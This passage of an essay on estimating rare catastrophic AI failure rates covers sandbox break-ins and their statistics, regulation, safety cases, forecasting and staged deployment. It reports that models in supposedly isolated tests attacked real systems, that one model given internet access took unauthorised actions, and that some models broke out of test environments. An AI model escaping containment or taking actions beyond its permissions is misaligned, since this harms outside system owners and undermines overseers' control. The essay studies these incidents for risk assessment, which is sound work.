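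None of these four incidents was a catastrophe, but they show how hard it is to give a meaningful failure rate. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three of them, or one in 47,000. A later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found all four but no others as serious, or one in 120 million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, mostly because the later search included a huge number of transcripts from situations where such a break-in was very unlikely. The four incidents also had a common cause, so a formula that assumes independent failures doesn't apply.

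The incidents also show that a test may contain failures nobody has found. The first search missed the fourth case because it left out a whole set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

A tail fitted to severity scores from earlier, properly isolated tests could not have predicted these break-ins. If the score measured damage to real systems, every earlier test would have scored zero. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) studies a similar simple model, in which losses are zero until some condition passes a threshold, after which they can become very large. Data from below the threshold contain no tail to fit. If the score measured how aggressively the model attacked, high values would have been common, because attacking was part of the task. The score would also have been the same whether the target was real or simulated.

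A developer who had thought of the problem could have estimated the risk in two parts:

P(break-in) = P(test is connected) · P(model attacks a real system | test is connected)

Auditing the test setups could provide evidence about the first part. For the second, the developer could build an isolated copy of part of the internet, tell models that they were in a simulation, and check whether they stopped when they found signs that the systems were real. Both estimates would be rough, but neither requires extrapolating the tail of a distribution. The hard part was thinking of the scenario beforehand.

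Ord and colleagues' formula also fits this case. The argument for safety was that an isolated model can't harm outsiders, so the probability of harm is zero if the isolation works, and nearly all the risk came from the chance that the isolation didn't work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Earlier tests might have been more useful for predicting that case, because the model was working under conditions the testers intended.

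### What certifiers ask for

Even aviation regulators don't ask for statistical proof that software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Bishop and colleagues (2022) explain that developers of aircraft software need only show that they followed approved practices for building and checking it. An aviation standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of how the software was developed, because the available methods were not trustworthy enough. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good development practice and independent checks, including statistical tests. But it has usually applied this approach to systems with less extreme targets, which work alongside other layers of protection.

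The new AI laws also focus on process. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these core duties sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Companies' own frameworks generally list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. An audit can show whether a company followed its framework, but this doesn't establish how often its model will fail.

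Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that these usually make yes-or-no claims, such as the claim that releasing a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It proposes adding a probability that the main claim is true. That probability would be useful, but it isn't the probability of a failure. A developer could be 99% confident that a risk is acceptable without saying how large the risk is.

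### Should anyone state a number?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction from AI to supply a base rate, and that no theory can replace one in the way physics does for asteroid impacts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median for experienced forecasters was 0.38%.

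The essay also explains why track records can't settle the disagreement. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

The best reply to the essay's criticism is that governments have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials. Allowing a risky project to continue is also a choice, and rough expert judgments may be the only evidence available. The criticism is also weaker for a narrower question, such as how often a particular model deletes files without permission, because a developer can collect data on that. It is stronger when the failure is rarer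 and less like anything in the tests.

Other researchers want developers to state numbers along with the assumptions behind them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier work and say they never meant to set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the testing equipment and the method of recognising failures could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini still favour probabilities, because a calculation showing how little confidence the evidence supports is useful in itself.

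Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to get such numbers for disasters that have never happened. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate their probability and cost. A US terrorism insurance programme has done something similar, asking insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The proposed method might have helped with the 2026 break-ins, since a scenario about a test with a faulty connection doesn't seem far-fetched.

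Littlewood and Strigini describe critics of numerical claims, who argue that demanding a number tempts people to deceive themselves. A developer under pressure to release a model can choose assumptions that give an acceptable answer, and reviewers may not be able to show that the assumptions are wrong. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove uncertainty about events nobody has imagined.

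There is better evidence for a more modest position, which is to use the estimates only to compare risks and decide where to look. OpenAI's deployment simulation usually predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common, even though one of its rates was wrong by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues themselves say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. Structural engineers and researchers who search for extreme events also get good results from rough rankings. But a ranking can't show whether the safest option is safe enough. A model ten times safer than another could still cause a catastrophe every year. The decision whether to release it depends on an absolute level of risk, even if nobody writes that level down.

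The remaining option is to rely on proofs or restrictions instead of estimates. A proof can cover every input, including ones that no test would ever contain. But Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For an AI agent, a developer might prove that a program can't open certain files, but nobody has a formal description of harm that covers everything an agent might do. Similarly, a proof that a test environment blocks all internet traffic would not help if someone had set up the environment differently from the description.

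Restrictions can work even when nobody understands the model well. An agent without access to a company's backups can't delete them, whatever its failure rate. But restrictions make an agent less useful, and they sometimes fail. According to Anthropic's July post, OpenAI's models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment. Restrictions may also be most likely to fail when the model is most dangerous, because a model that is good at attacking computer systems is also good at finding holes in its own restrictions. Developers therefore can't just multiply the probability of misbehaviour by the probability that the restrictions fail.

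A developer could also limit how much a model is used. Under Bishop and colleagues' method, a developer who is 92% confident that a model has no dangerous faults can run it on a million tasks and, if nothing goes wrong, be 95% confident that nothing will go wrong in the next five million. At a billion tasks a day, a full release would reach five million in about seven minutes, so the developer would have to expand in stages. Four stages, each five times as large as all earlier use combined, would take the total from one million tasks to about 1.3 billion.

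This is a sensible way to introduce a product whose failures are tolerable, but a 5% chance of catastrophe at any stage is far too high. Reducing it to 1% would require about 98% confidence before the first task, and a new version of the model would need its own evidence.
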